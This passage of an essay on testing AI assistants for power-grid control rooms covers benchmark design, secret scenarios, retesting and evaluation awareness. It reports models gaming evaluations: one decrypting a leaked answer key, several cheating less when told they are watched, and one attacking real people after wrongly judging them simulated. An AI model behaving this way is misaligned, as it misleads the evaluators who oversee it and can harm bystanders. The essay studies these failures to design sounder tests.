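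Li and colleagues recommend a shared set of 8 to 10 benchmarks for agents in general, and the same idea could work within a sector. But the sample needs to be large. On a 50-scenario test, the gap between 80% and 88% is only four scenarios, which could easily be luck. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take a few hundred scenarios. Shared scenarios also have to leave out whatever is peculiar to one utility's grid, which was the reason for tailoring the test. Once a shared set matters commercially, suppliers will tune their systems to it.

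Better reporting is an easier improvement. Li and colleagues want the report for every benchmark to cover, among other things, what the agent was allowed to do, how realistic the environment was, how often the agent refused harmless requests and how much the results varied between runs. These are modest demands, but 26 of the 45 entries in their wider catalogue lacked even a basic figure such as the number of tasks or tools. A utility could use such a report to judge whether another utility's test resembled its own work, but it still couldn't convert a score on one test into a score on another.

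Few people know both AI and the sector, which limits the number of good scenarios. Reusable templates can help by letting developers apply one specialist's work to many tasks. In ST-WebAgentBench, a specialist can define a rule such as "ask before an irreversible action" once, and developers can then fill in the details for each task. NIST used a language model for a similar purpose, turning a few interviews into 107 scenarios.

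Templates work best for rules that software can easily check, which affects what a test covers. Only 118 of ST-WebAgentBench's 3,057 rules concern how an agent handles errors, partly because the benchmark could test this only where an application produced a predictable fault. In a control room, the response to faulty equipment may be the most important thing to test. Specialists should probably leave routine scenarios to templates and spend their time on equipment faults, though someone still has to check that the routine scenarios make sense.

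### Secret scenarios

Publishing a test can make its results unreliable. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information on the web, had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, so a model could come across them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Encryption alone therefore doesn't adequately protect a public answer key from a capable model with internet access. Publishing grid scenarios may also reveal a network's weak points to attackers.

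But secrecy also makes errors in a test harder to find and fix. Outsiders were able to repair more than a thousand faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read them. If a utility's marking program classified a safe switching plan as dangerous, and only the utility's staff could see the scenario, the error might go uncorrected for years. A supplier that failed would also have no way to show that the test was wrong.

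An independent auditor could inspect the full set of scenarios under a confidentiality agreement. The tester could publish the method and a few examples, then release old scenarios once it has replaced them. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the scenario file before the test, so the auditor can later confirm nobody swapped hard scenarios for easy ones.

None of this is as good as open criticism. A fingerprint shows that the scenarios didn't change, but they may have been poor from the start. The published examples may be better than the hidden ones, and a power company can't release an old scenario while the weak point in it still exists. The auditor would need to understand both AI and power grids, so she would come from the same small group of specialists that everyone is trying to hire.

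### Retesting after a change

A result holds only for the configuration tested, so a utility has to decide after every change whether to test again. Suppose a supplier updates its model every two months and the utility changes a tool or an instruction every month. If a full test takes two weeks, testing after all 18 changes would take 36 weeks a year, and most utilities would probably start skipping tests.

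A more practical arrangement is to run one day of regression tests after every change and the full test only after a new model arrives, which would take about 15 working weeks a year. The utility should also run the full test after any change that lets the assistant do something new, such as sending commands when it could previously only read measurements. This requires the supplier to announce its updates and keep the old version available until the utility has finished testing. A small utility may have to get these commitments into the contract, because it won't have much influence later.

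Regression tests mostly look for known failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Rerunning the old tests more often would not have helped, because the model could now keep working for longer. When an AI system gains an ability like this, specialists have to write new scenarios, and the utility should limit what the system may do until they have.

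A test can also become outdated even if the AI system doesn't change. If the utility connects a large battery to its grid, the old test scenarios no longer match the network.

### When a model suspects a test

Any test with artificial scenarios has a further problem if the AI system can tell that they're artificial. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance when it has a chance to misbehave. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports the 96% figure.

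The figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases, or even that it was sure it was in a test. Judging how well it distinguishes tests from real work would also require a matching figure for real work. If Mythos 5.2 had the same suspicion in 5% of ordinary jobs, it could tell the two apart quite well, but at 90% its suspicion would depend little on whether it was being tested. Rates also vary between models. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced such awareness in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

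A grid operator needs to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 contains little information about this. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and found that treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic hardly estimated whether those choices became safer or by how much.

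Two experiments from November 2026 appear to conflict. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

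The OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling agents they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for made a large one. Naming the wrong purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from naming the right one. This may be compatible with peralice's finding, because the line peralice added also hinted at the purpose by mentioning behaviour. All six models in the OpenAI study did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so it's wrong to assume that a model will always behave better when it suspects a test.

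Sector simulations are vulnerable to this when they test language models, such as the agents in Project Logos, an assistant that drafts suspicious activity reports, and most of the systems Stormbreaker is designed for. A forecasting program or a conventional grid controller doesn't reason about whether it is in a test, although its designers can still exploit the simulator, as Krame Kadurha and colleagues openly did. The 96% figure comes from a single model in an alignment evaluation, so we can't use it to predict how often an assistant would recognise a simulated grid or how many of its switching proposals would change as a result.

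A utility can measure how differently an assistant acts when told it is being tested, and has better material for this than the makers of most general-purpose benchmarks. It could take 400 real moments from its control-room logs and give each one to the assistant twice, once unchanged and once with a note saying that this is a test of safe switching. Suppose the assistant makes 24 unsafe proposals without the note (6%) and 8 with it (2%). An obvious test would then make the assistant look three times safer than it is on the unchanged logs, so the utility should use the 6% when it applies its acceptance threshold. Even 6% could be too low if the assistant also treats the unchanged version as a test, so a shadow trial with live data would be a useful check.

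Simulated emergencies are harder to pass off as real because real ones are rare. If a utility simulates 500 double line failures for every real one, an assistant that always guesses "simulation" will be right 99.8% of the time and wrong only when two lines really fail.

Claude Mythos 5 made this kind of mistake in July 2026, when it tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity test it was taking at the AI Security Institute. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

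Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. A utility should therefore count an unsafe switching proposal as a failure even if the assistant wrote "this is probably a drill" in its notes. Safe proposals with the same note are harder to interpret, because the assistant might have acted differently if it had believed the storm was real.
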